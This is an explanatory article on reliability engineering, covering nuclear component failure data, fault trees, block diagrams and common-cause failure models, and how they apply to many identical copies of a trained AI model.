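# Component failure rates, common-cause failure and identical copies of an AI model

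## Parts, copies and the two ways equipment fails

Reliability engineers estimate how often equipment will fail. They usually divide a system into its parts, find a failure rate for each part from records of past use, and combine those rates into a figure for the whole system. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the right answer only when the parts fail independently. Often they do not, because a flood, a bad maintenance procedure or a flaw in a shared design can make several parts fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

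AI developers, and the government institutes that study their systems, have begun to borrow safety arguments that use component failure rates. AI systems differ from pumps and valves in two ways that affect the calculations. A trained neural network has no obvious parts that an engineer could count, and its developer may run thousands of identical copies at the same time.

### What a safety case argues

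A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Safety Case*, a glossary entry drawn from its Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and specific to one application in one operating environment. A safety case for a helicopter over the North Sea therefore does not cover the same helicopter in a desert.

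The British nuclear industry adopted the safety case formally in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building have since followed. In the nuclear industry the organisation with legal responsibility for the site, the "dutyholder", writes and owns the case. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance for inspectors, with the aim of returning these cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents. (ONR is the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator.)

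The AI field adopted safety cases late. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues think that much of this work uses the name without the method. They say the usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are one step among many.

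Much of that engineering evidence concerns parts, because reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them. Operators constantly start, stop and test thousands of pumps and valves, so these parts fail often enough to produce usable statistics. In a safety case, engineers can then use the rates of common failures, such as a pump not starting, to estimate the chance of a meltdown.

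According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation of this kind gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and the agency therefore avoided further numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry had already turned to such analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

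### How engineers count the failures of a part

A component is a part with a clear boundary, whose failures an engineer can define and count separately from the system's. Engineers have to decide where that boundary lies. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) compiles failure data from US nuclear power plants for the regulator's risk models. It defines a "motor-driven pump" as the pump together with its motor and its local circuit breaker, lubrication or cooling, instruments and control circuits. A stuck breaker therefore counts as a pump failure, but a loss of the plant's main electrical supply does not, because the supply is outside the boundary and has its own failure rate.

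Once the boundary is fixed, failures are simple to count. Equipment that waits until someone needs it, like a fire extinguisher or a standby pump, has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails each time it is needed. Equipment that has to keep going, like a refrigerator, has a failure rate, which is the chance that it fails per hour of running. The following figures from Ma and colleagues cover 2006 to 2020.

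| Component and failure | Failures | Demands | Estimated chance per demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standby motor-driven pump does not start | 227 | 410,593 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Standby turbine-driven pump does not start | 105 | 22,512 | about 1 in 190 |
| Motor-operated valve does not open or close | 346 | 593,626 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Explosive-operated valve does not open | 3 | 674 | about 1 in 220 |

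Dividing 227 by 410,593 gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,800 for the motor-driven pump, slightly lower than the table's figure. The table's estimate differs because it allows for variation between plants, which is wide. In the fitted distribution, 90% of the values lie between about 1 in 9,200 and about 1 in 720. A pump's quoted failure probability is an average over a population, so any particular pump may be much better or worse.

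Once the same pumps have started, they fail at an estimated rate of about 91 per million hours in the first hour of running and about 8 per million hours after that. An engineer who used a single combined rate would underestimate the risk of failure in short runs and overestimate it in long ones.

Analysts also have to choose what counts as a failure. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, tracked the emergency diesel generators that power a nuclear plant when the grid goes down. Editions of that study up to 2015 also counted generators found in a degraded state that would probably have led to failure within a 24-hour run; later editions count only outright failures. Much of the data comes from scheduled tests, and a generator that starts in a test might behave differently in a real blackout. Ma therefore compares unplanned starts with the test data to check whether the tests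 reflect performance in emergencies.

### Redundancy, and what independence buys

Redundancy means having more than one item able to do a job, so that the system still works if one fails. Spare tyres and hospital backup generators are examples. *Redundancy and Single Failure Criterion*, an online primer on nuclear safety, describes reactor systems with three units that can each do the whole job, or four that can each do half of it. Either arrangement can lose any two units and still work. The units may be identical or "diverse", meaning they do the same job with different designs.

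How much a spare improves reliability depends on whether it fails independently of the item it backs up. Two items are independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their individual chances. If two standby pumps are independent and each has a 1 in 1,700 chance of not starting, both will fail to start about once in 2.9 million demands.

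That is a remarkable return on one extra pump, and it is also a figure that nobody has observed. The whole American industry logged only 410,593 starts of such pumps in fifteen years, so the 1 in 2.9 million rests on the multiplication, and the multiplication rests on independence. Without that assumption the rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

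If the chance that the second pump fails when the first has failed stays at 1 in 1,700, the spare is worth its price. If that chance rises to 1 in 10, the pair fails about once in 17,000 demands. If the second pump always fails when the first does, it adds no protection.

Software engineers have also been tempted to get high reliability by combining less reliable parts. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, give the example of a safety system made of three separately written programs, any one of which can do the job. Showing that a program fails no more than once in 100 demands is cheap, while showing one in a million for a single program is very expensive. If the three programs failed independently, showing one in 100 for each would establish one in a million for the system. Most of the paper concerns why programmers cannot assume this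 independence, even when separate teams write the programs.

### Random failures and design faults

Whether the second factor in that rule stays small depends largely on why the first item failed.

A random failure comes from wear, damage or chance physical events, and it happens to individual units at different times. Suppose a pump's bearing wears out in March. The bearing in an identical pump, made in the same factory in the same week, may last another four years because its metal and history are slightly different. The first pump's failure is therefore little evidence of whether the second will work on the day the operator needs it.

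A design fault is a flaw present in every unit built to the same design, and it shows whenever the triggering conditions occur. Suppose the maker of both pumps chose a seal that softens above 90 degrees. The pumps will run for years without leaking if the water stays cool, but both will leak when hotter water reaches them, as would any others of the same model.

The standard example of common-cause failure is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, with identical hardware and software, to measure its attitude and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside, ready for the main computer to switch to it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that both units stopped almost together, the standby first, about 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence. The rocket then veered off its path,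 broke up and exploded.

The software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. At one point it converted a quantity called the horizontal bias from one number format to another, and on Ariane 5's trajectory the value was too large for the conversion. The programmers had checked for this kind of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they believed the values could not grow too large. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test of the unit used it. The function containing the conversion served no purpose after lift-off.

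The arithmetic error destroyed the rocket because the specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The rule made sense if an error meant a broken chip, since a healthy, identical backup unit would take over. But the backup was running the same program on the same flight, so it shut down too. The Inquiry Board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures", and concluded that two healthy units had been switched off as a result. It recommended that engineers instead treat software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

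The second unit would probably have saved the flight if a circuit had burnt out in the first, but even ten units would not have protected it from the conversion error.

Identical copies can also be a problem in systems that compare the answers of several units and go with the majority. Voting catches a unit that disagrees with the others, but Salako and Strigini note that identical copies with the same fault may produce wrong results that are plausible and consistent with each other, leaving no disagreement to detect.

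Although similar units are exposed to the same flaws, their similarity also lets an engineer learn the failure rate of one from the history of the others. The failure records above exist because about a hundred American nuclear plants run pumps similar enough for their data to be pooled.

### A trained model and its copies

A neural network is a very long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns an input into an output. The weights are the numbers that determine how it does so, and a large model has billions of them or more. During training, a program adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The developer then saves the weights in a file.

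A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes in text that software has split into short pieces called tokens. The network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness or have the software always pick the most likely token.

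A copy is one running instance of a model. To serve many customers, a company loads the same weights onto many machines, and each machine handles many conversations. All copies of a model share these weights, just as all installations of a program share the same code, so any flaw introduced in training is present in every copy.

Copies can still differ in their inputs, since one may be summarising a contract while another debugs a website. Their instructions can also differ, because the business that deploys a model usually puts its own text ahead of the customer's request, telling the model what role to play and what to refuse. If that text comes from a template, copies that use the template share any mistake in it.

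Sampling gives two copies different random draws even when every word of their input is the same. The weights set the odds of those draws, however. Suppose that on some question a model gives 8% of its probability to a wrong answer. Out of a thousand copies facing that question, about eighty will get it wrong, and which eighty is a matter of luck. If the wrong answer has 99.9% of the probability, nearly all of them will, and asking a second copy to check the first achieves very little. Call the chance that a model, sampled once, fails on a given input x its failure function, θ(x). It belongs to the model, and every copy inherits it. (Salako and Strigini use the same symbol for a related quantity, the "difficulty function": the chance that a randomly selected version of a program fails on a given demand.)

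The last difference between copies is hardware. A server can overheat or lose power, largely independently of other servers. These are ordinary random failures, and spare servers handle them well. Different chips also round arithmetic slightly differently, which can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens a copy picks. This adds some variation between copies, but their weights remain the same.

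The machines running a deployed model break one at a time, as standby pumps do, but a flaw in the model's weights is present in every copy, like the design fault in the Ariane software. Because outputs are sampled, the flaw may show in some copies and not in others. The method used for pumps requires a boundary, a definition of failure and a long count of demands. Does a trained network have internal parts for which an engineer could supply these? And when a thousand copies are running, do they count as a thousand independent items, one, or some number in between?

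## How fault trees and reliability block diagrams calculate system failure

A pump's failure probability is of little use until an engineer has described how the pump works with the parts around it. Engineers use two kinds of diagram for this. A fault tree traces a failure of the whole system back to failures of its parts. A reliability block diagram shows which combinations of working parts keep the system running.

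Suppose we want to calculate how often a small water system fails to deliver water. The system has two pumps side by side, either of which can supply all the water needed, and the water from both passes through one valve. Each pump fails on 1 demand in 100 and the valve on 1 in 10,000 (round figures, for easy arithmetic).

### Building the tree

The US nuclear regulator taught fault trees to its staff and contractors from 1975, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues turned the course into a textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981). NASA's handbook updates that textbook for aerospace.

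The analyst begins by naming the failure of interest, called the top event. Here it is "no water gets past the valve on demand". The analyst writes down the immediate causes of that event, then the causes of those causes, and stops on reaching failures for which data exist. These are the basic events. A gate joins each event to its causes. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate needs all of them. The tree for the water system is short:

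- No water gets past the valve (OR gate)
  - The valve fails to open (basic event V)
  - Neither pump delivers water (AND gate)
    - Pump A fails (basic event A)
    - Pump B fails (basic event B)

NASA advises analysts to stop breaking a system down at the highest level for which there are data, usually a whole pump or valve, unless that part shares hardware with something else in the tree. Breaking each pump down into bearings, seals and windings tends to give a less certain answer, because data on bearings are worse than data on pumps.

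At an OR gate with two causes, A and B, the probability is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both).

The subtraction is there because adding the two probabilities counts the cases where both occur twice.

An AND gate uses the rule given earlier for a pair of standby pumps. If the causes are independent, that rule reduces to multiplying their probabilities.

At an OR gate, the sum P(A) + P(B) is never lower than the true probability, however the events are related, so adding is conservative. At an AND gate, multiplying P(A) by P(B) can greatly underestimate the probability of failure if the events are dependent. Redundant equipment always sits under AND gates, so assuming independence without justification can make a redundant system look much safer than it is.

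### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. In the water system, "valve fails and pump A fails" is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the valve's failure alone is enough. The minimal cut sets are {V} and {A, B}.

Larger trees need algebra. Engineers write + for OR and · for AND, so the water system is

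Top = V + A·B.

Brackets multiply out as in ordinary arithmetic, so A·(B + C) becomes A·B + A·C. Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, an event combined with itself is just that event (A·A = A), and a cut set drops out if it contains a smaller one (V + V·A = V). Correct trees for the same system reduce to the same minimal cut sets, even if two analysts draw them quite differently.

The list of cut sets is useful even without probabilities because it shows the single points of failure, which are the cut sets with only one event. In this system, the valve is a single point of failure.

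To get the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results:

P(top) ≈ 0.0001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.

The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. The addition, which engineers call the rare event approximation, ignores the small chance that both cut sets occur on the same demand. Here that chance is 0.0001 × 0.0001, so the exact answer is 0.00019999. NASA puts the approximation's error at no more than about 10% when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and advises a more exact method when the cut set probabilities add up to more than 0.1. When failures are frequent, the sum can exceed 1. Ten independent single-event cut sets of probability 0.2 each add up to 2, but the true probability is about 0.89.

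A binary decision diagram is an exact method that calculates the probability by taking the events one at a time. If the valve fails (0.0001), the system fails. If the valve works (0.9999), the system fails only if A and B both fail (0.0001). These two cases cannot both happen on one demand, so the probability of system failure is exactly the sum of their probabilities, 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0001 = 0.00019999.

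Nobody does this by hand for a power station, because some trees have more than a million minimal cut sets. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2006) documents the regulator's software, which removes non-minimal cut sets. The software can also drop cut sets that contain more events than the user allows, or whose probability is below a limit the user sets. NASA mentions a cut-off of one in a trillion and estimates that the result is usually still accurate to two significant figures, which is more accurate than the input data.

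The cut sets also show where spending would improve reliability. In the water system, the valve is a hundred times less likely to fail than a pump, but it causes half of the system's failures. A third pump would reduce the system's chance of failure from 2 in 10,000 to about 1.01 in 10,000. A fourth would change almost nothing, because the valve would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. In real fault trees, too, a few events usually contribute most of the probability. NASA reports that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability.

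### The same system as a block diagram

In a reliability block diagram, each block represents a part, and lines connect the blocks from left to right. The system works if there is an unbroken path of working blocks from one end to the other, much as current flows through a circuit if enough switches are closed. The layout shows which combinations of working parts keep the system running, and it may differ from how the parts are physically connected.

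Block diagrams usually start from reliability, R, the chance that a part works. If q is the chance that it fails, R = 1 − q. Three basic formulas apply to independent blocks.

| Arrangement | What the system needs | Chance that it works | Fault tree equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series | Every block | R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ | OR gate over the failures |
| Parallel | At least one block | 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) | AND gate over the failures |
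| k-out-of-n, identical blocks | At least k of the n | Sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × Rⁱ × qⁿ⁻ⁱ | Gate that needs n − k + 1 failures |

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i blocks from n.

In the water system, the two pumps are in parallel, and the pair is in series with the valve. The pair works with probability 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999. Multiplying this by the valve's 0.9999 probability of working gives 0.99980001, so the system fails with probability 0.00019999, the same result as the decision diagram.

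The k-out-of-n formula also shows that the two reactor arrangements described earlier, three full-capacity units and four half-capacity ones, are not equally reliable, although each can lose any two units and still work. Suppose each unit fails 1 time in 100, independently. The three-unit system fails only if all three units fail, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The four-unit system needs two working units, so it fails if three or more are down, and the formula gives a probability of about 4 in a million. A fault tree gives the same answer by adding up the four ways to pick three failed units out of four, each with a probability of about 1 in a million.

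Converting between a reliability block diagram and a fault tree is mechanical. The water system works if the valve works and at least one pump works. Negating each statement and swapping "and" with "or" gives the fault tree, in which the system fails if the valve fails or both pumps fail. Smith and colleagues explain that the regulator's program expands k-out-of-n gates into ordinary ANDs and ORs before it looks for cut sets.

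When parts in series have constant failure rates, the rates add, so two parts that fail 3 and 5 times per million hours make a system that fails 8 times per million hours. For parts in parallel, multiplying the rates does not give the system's failure rate, because the product is in units of "per hour squared". The analyst has to first convert each rate into a probability of failure over a stated period, or use a formula that allows for repair.

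### One event in two branches

So far each basic event has appeared once. Now suppose both pumps run off one electrical supply, S, which fails 1 time in 1,000. Pump A delivers no water if it breaks or S fails, and the same is true of pump B, so the failure of S appears in both branches of the AND gate.

An analyst who treats the branches as independent finds that each fails with probability of about 0.011, multiplies, and gets 1.2 in 10,000 for losing both pumps. The algebra gives a different answer:

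(A + S)·(B + S) = A·B + A·S + S·B + S·S = A·B + S.

The supply is a cut set on its own, so the probability of system failure is 0.0001 + 0.001, or 11 in 10,000, about nine times the naive figure.

The software calculates this correctly only if S has the same name in both places. If one engineer enters it as "supply, pump A" and another as "supply, pump B", the program treats them as separate events and reports that two failures are needed to bring down the system when one is enough. NASA advises teams to agree on a naming scheme before they build the tree, because renaming events later is laborious and introduces mistakes. It applies the same rule to human error, so a technician's slip that could disable two components must be entered as a separate event with the same name wherever it appears.

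In a block diagram, the solution is to draw the shared supply once, in series with the pair of pumps. The parallel formula does not apply if the supply appears in both branches, because the branches are then not independent.

Shared supplies of this kind are common. *System Study* (Ma, 2025), which evaluates the emergency power systems of 93 American reactors, notes that a plant's diesel generators usually draw fuel from a common tank, through a smaller tank for each engine. Adding generators does not protect against a fault in the common tank. A fault tree accounts for such dependencies correctly only if the analyst knows about them and can name the shared event. For causes that nobody has listed, engineers add an allowance estimated from past cases in which several components failed together.

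### Where the basic numbers come from

The probabilities at the bottom of the tree come mostly from service records. For the 234 diesel generators that supply emergency power at American nuclear plants, Ma's earlier study counted 282 failures to start in 105,430 demands between 1998 and 2022, or 2.7 per 1,000. The regulator's risk models use a slightly lower estimate, 2.2 per 1,000, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 3.0. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, this estimate uses only 15 years of data because performance has improved and older records would make today's equipment look worse than it is.

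More than 95% of the generators' demands are tests. For the comparison with real emergencies, Ma used the cases from 2003 to 2022 in which a generator had to start because its plant had lost power to an essential electrical line. There were 597 such demands and no failures to start, compared with 1.3 failures expected from the industry rate. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 597 successes in a row would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 1 in 200, about twice the figure in the risk models.

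Starting is also only part of the job. The records separate failure to start from failure to take up the load and run for the first hour (3.3 per 1,000 demands) and failure to keep running after that (1.2 per 1,000 hours). For the last of these, the analyst needs the length of the task, t, and a constant failure rate, λ. The chance of failing within that time is

P = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is below 0.1.

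For the remaining 23 hours of a one-day blackout, this comes to about 27 per 1,000. The three ways of failing are inputs to an OR gate, and their probabilities add up to roughly 33 per 1,000, or about 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 450 for failure to start alone.

Parts on standby can also break unnoticed between tests. If a part breaks at rate λ and is tested every T hours, a failure goes undetected for T/2 hours on average, so the chance that the part is broken when needed is about ½λT. A part that breaks 5 times per million hours and is tested every 720 hours has about a 1.8 in 1,000 chance of being broken when needed. Testing twice as often halves that chance.

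Analysts then put these numbers into fault trees like the ones above, but much larger. Ma's 2025 study calculates how often a plant's whole emergency power supply fails to start. At plants that effectively need one generator out of two, the average is about 9 in 10,000. Squaring the 2.2 per 1,000 for a single generator would give about 5 in a million, nearly 200 times lower.

Much of the gap comes from other cut sets. Generators are out of service for testing or maintenance about 1.5% of the time. The chance that one is out and the other then fails to start is 2 × 0.015 × 0.0022, or about 7 in 100,000, which is about fourteen times the chance that both fail to start. The trees also include electrical equipment and failures from a shared cause. A minority of bad cases raises the average too, and the median for these plants is only 2.4 in 10,000. At plants that need one generator out of three,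 the average is about 4 in 10,000. The plants differ in other ways too, but a third generator clearly reduces the chance of system failure by far less than the factor of several hundred that multiplying by its failure probability would give.

### What the calculation assumes

Whichever diagram the engineer draws, the answer depends on these assumptions:

- The system divides into parts with clear boundaries, and someone can define and count the failures of each part.
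- A failure rate measured on parts in one system holds for similar parts in another.
- The analyst knows how the parts combine, so that the tree includes every important way for the system to fail.
- The basic events are independent of each other, apart from any dependence that the tree shows explicitly.

Component boundaries are partly a matter of convention, but the failure data and the fault tree must use the same ones. In Ma's records, a diesel generator includes its engine, fuel and oil systems, starting air, output breaker and local controls, but not the room's ventilation or the sequencer, a device that reconnects the plant's equipment to the generator in order. A start that takes more than 20 seconds counts as a failure. An analyst who uses these figures for the generator counts the breaker twice if it also has its own basic event, and misses sequencer failures if the tree leaves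 out the sequencer. Boundaries are harder to draw in a trained network, because its billions of weights do not come as separate machines the way pumps and generators do.

A failure rate measured in one system is only a partial guide to another. NASA ranks sources of failure data from records of the same component on actual missions down to standard handbooks. It warns that uncertainty about whether a figure applies can be much larger than the figure's statistical uncertainty. In the diesel data, for example, two manufacturers' machines failed about three times as often as the industry average predicts: 38 failures against 12 expected for one, and 25 against 9 for the other. The two made only seven of the generators between them, so their failures barely change the industry average, but that average would mislead a plant that owned one of their machines. Maintenance matters even more. *Reliability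 of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, found that measures of reliability vary by more than a factor of ten with the level of upkeep.

The constant rate λ is also a simplification. It holds only after early defects have appeared and before wear begins.

The hardest assumption to check is that the tree is complete. Some omissions are deliberate. NASA's ground rules normally exclude conditions outside the design limits, and also operator actions that nobody requested, because the list of possible wrong actions is almost unlimited. A tree for Ariane 5's guidance units that contained only hardware failures would have had no branch for a number too large to convert, so it would have given a low failure probability that was irrelevant to the actual failure. NASA calls top-event probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious"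 and says they generally mean the analyst has missed more likely ways to fail. An implausibly low result is a reason to look for missing branches.

Failures can be statistically dependent even when no physical cause links the parts, because the analyst estimates their probabilities from the same information. Suppose it is equally likely that a certain model of pump fails 1 time in 50 or practically never. The average failure probability is 1 in 100, and squaring it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that two pumps both fail. But two pumps of the same model are either both poor or both good, so the chance that both fail is half of 1 in 2,500, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice as high. In general, if p is the uncertain failure probability, the average of p² is the square of the average of p plus the variance of p. The regulator's software lets analysts put such events into a "correlation class", and it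 gives every member of the class the same value when it varies the uncertain probabilities.

The spread in the regulator's estimates has a modest effect for diesel generators. It raises the chance that two generators both fail to start by about 4%, and the chance that both fail to load and run for the first hour by about 28%. A cause that physically disables both generators at once can increase the chance of both failing by far more, up to the failure probability of a single generator.

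## How engineers count failures that share a cause

The analyst could include the water system's shared electrical supply in the fault tree because they knew about it. Engineers have several ways to calculate an allowance for shared causes that nobody has listed.

### Root causes and coupling factors

If the items in a common-cause failure also fail in the same way, engineers call it a common-mode failure. An example is a flood that shorts out two pump motors. If the flood instead shorts out one motor and washes debris into a valve, which jams open, the two failures share a cause but not a mode.

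Definitions of common-cause failure differ in how much has to fail. The definition in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, requires the shared cause to make the whole system fail (quoted in Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause Failures*). Under that definition, losing two of four generators would not count if the other two could do the job. American nuclear statistics do count such partial losses.

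The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a common-cause failure in terms of a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the reason an item failed, such as the wrong grease in a bearing. The coupling factor is whatever exposed the other items to the same cause, such as one technician greasing every pump. A common-cause failure requires both, so an engineer can prevent it by removing either one, for instance by having different people service the pumps.

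The American standard for reactor risk analysis lists four coupling factors to consider: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's analysts, says there is no guidance on how to weigh them. For example, there is no rule for when a different manufacturer is enough to exclude a pump from a group with which it shares everything else. The people who built the regulator's risk models relied largely on experience to define the groups.

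Coupling can also remain after engineers deliberately try to avoid it. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps. Using different drives protected the plant against a motor fault, but not against a fault in a part that both kinds of pump contained.

A cascade differs from a common-cause failure in that one failure causes the next. If two pumps share a load and one stops, the other may overheat from carrying all of it. The loss of Ariane 5 involved both kinds of failure. The same arithmetic error shut down both guidance units, which was a common-cause failure. A cascade followed. According to the Inquiry Board, the active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight readings and swung the engine nozzles hard over. The rocket then turned so sharply that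 the force of the air tore it apart.

Engineers can usually trace the route of a cascade and draw it in the fault tree, so the numerical allowances do not need to cover it.

### The beta factor

The oldest allowance is a single number, which nuclear engineers introduced in 1974. The beta factor, β, is the share of an item's failures that also take out all its redundant partners. If an item fails with total probability q, shared causes account for βq and the item's own troubles for (1 − β)q. For two items, either of which can do the job,

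P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)q)² + βq.

Each pump in the water system fails 1 time in 100, and if the pumps fail independently, the system fails on about 2 demands in 10,000. Suppose instead that β is 0.1. The probability that both pumps fail separately is then 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081, and the probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Adding the valve's 0.0001 gives 0.001181, so the system fails on about 12 demands in 10,000, about six times as often as with independent pumps.

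The beta factor also changes what a further pump is worth.

| Pumps in the water system | System failures per 10,000 demands, independent pumps | System failures per 10,000 demands, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 101 | 101 |
| Two | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| Three | 1.01 | 11.0 |

Adding a second pump still makes the system much more reliable, but adding a third barely helps, because the shared cause disables all three.

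Making each pump more reliable also helps less than the product rule implies, because the pair's failure probability is close to βq when q is small. If each pump became ten times more reliable, two independent pumps would fail together a hundred times less often, but two pumps with β = 0.1 would do so only about eleven times less often.

IEC 61508 has made the beta factor the usual method outside the nuclear industry. It applies one factor to dangerous failures that a system's self-tests detect, β_D, and another to those they miss:

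rate of common-cause failures = β × (undetected rate) + β_D × (detected rate).

Few industries have enough joint failures on record to calculate β, so engineers often score a design against a checklist instead, with items such as the physical separation of the units, their similarity and staff training. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 variants of the beta-factor model. Nine derive β from historical data, nine from expert scoring and two from both. Together, the scoring methods use 39 factors, most of them about the system's design.

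### Partial failures and shocks

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. This must be true for a group of two, but it is a pessimistic assumption for larger groups. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the model predicts lower reliability for highly redundant systems than their operators observe. This may be because most common-cause events are less severe than the model assumes. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events in American nuclear records between 1997 and 2020. Only 69 were "complete", meaning that they fully disabled every item in the group.

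The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, allows for partial losses. Take a group of m similar items and count the failure events in its history. If n₁ events disabled one item, n₂ disabled two, and so on, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

So α₂ is the fraction of failure events that disabled exactly two items. The probability that a shared cause disables a particular set of k items, and no others, is

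Qₖ = αₖ × q / C(m − 1, k − 1).

The divisor is the number of sets of k items that include any given item, and the formula spreads the probability evenly over them. This version assumes that the plant tests its items in turn rather than all at once. For three items, any one of which can do the job, the NRC gives

P(all three fail) ≈ (α₁q)³ + (3/2)(α₁q)(α₂q) + α₃q.

The terms cover the cases where all three items fail separately, where a shared cause disables two and the third fails by itself, and where a shared cause disables all three.

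In an invented example, q is 1 in 100, and 95% of failure events disable one pump, 3% disable two and 2% disable all three. The formula gives about 2 in 10,000. In the beta-factor model, β would be 0.05, the share of events that disabled more than one pump, and the result would be 5 in 10,000. That estimate is too high here because the model treats every loss of two pumps as a loss of three.

Many plant operators use the Multiple Greek Letter model, a close relative that expresses the same information as a chain of conditional probabilities. Here β would be 0.05, and a second factor, γ, would be 0.4, because two fifths of the failures that spread to a second pump also spread to the third.

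The binomial failure rate model, or binomial-shock model, starts from the cause instead of the count. Shocks such as a voltage surge or a dust storm strike the whole group at once, with probability s on any demand. Each item then fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a shock disables exactly k items out of m is

P(k fail) = s × C(m, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

Engineers usually add a separate term for "lethal" shocks, which disable everything, and another for failures that have nothing to do with shocks.

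If a shock comes on 1 demand in 100 and gives each item a 30% chance of failing, any one item fails from a shock on 3 demands in 1,000. Cubing that figure, as if the items failed independently, would put the chance of losing three items at 27 in a billion. The model gives 0.01 × 0.3³, or 27 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher because the shock reaches all three items at the same moment. Once the shock has arrived, each item fails or survives independently of the others.

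The binomial model uses the same s and p for a group of any size, whereas the alpha-factor model needs a new set of fractions for each size. This makes the binomial model convenient for large groups, provided p is the same for every shock. A similar model applies to copies of a language model that receive the same input, with a difficult input in place of the shock and the failure function θ(x) in place of p.

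### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Every model so far needs a number for how strongly the failures are linked. Some limits need only the failure probability of each item. Two items cannot both fail more often than either fails alone, so

P(A and B both fail) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

At the other extreme, the two failures may never coincide. They have to overlap only if their probabilities add up to more than 1, and then the probability that both occur is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. For reliable equipment the sum is below 1, so the lower limit is zero. Mathematicians call the upper and lower limits the Fréchet bounds.

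For the water system, the probability that both pumps fail is between 0 and 1 in 100. With the valve included, the system fails on between 1 and 101 demands in 10,000. Assuming independence gives 2 and the beta-factor model gives 12, both near the bottom of that range. Setting β to 1 gives the top of the range, where the second pump adds no protection.

The upper limit applies to any number of items, because a group cannot fail together more often than its most reliable member fails. Adding an item therefore lowers the limit only if that item is more reliable than all the others. Each of the three programs in the first section had been shown to fail no more than once in 100 demands. Without evidence about how their failures are related, 1 in 100 is also the lowest limit we can claim for all three failing together. Claiming 1 in a million requires either such evidence or one program that achieves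 that rate alone.

### Where the numbers come from

The evidence about dependent failures in American reactors comes from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. Plant operators report equipment failures to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Laboratory staff read those reports and the event reports that plants file with the NRC, and decide which failures shared a cause.

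The current parameters use events from 1 January 2006 to 31 December 2020. Earlier editions used events starting in 1997. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, moved to a rolling 15-year window so that the parameters would reflect recent performance and cover the same period as the regulator's failure rates for single components.

For most kinds of equipment, joint failures are too rare for simple division to work, so the laboratory starts from a general estimate, called a prior, and adjusts it with the records for each kind. The prior pools records for all kinds of equipment from 1997 to 2015. That period overlaps the later window by ten years, so some events influence the result twice.

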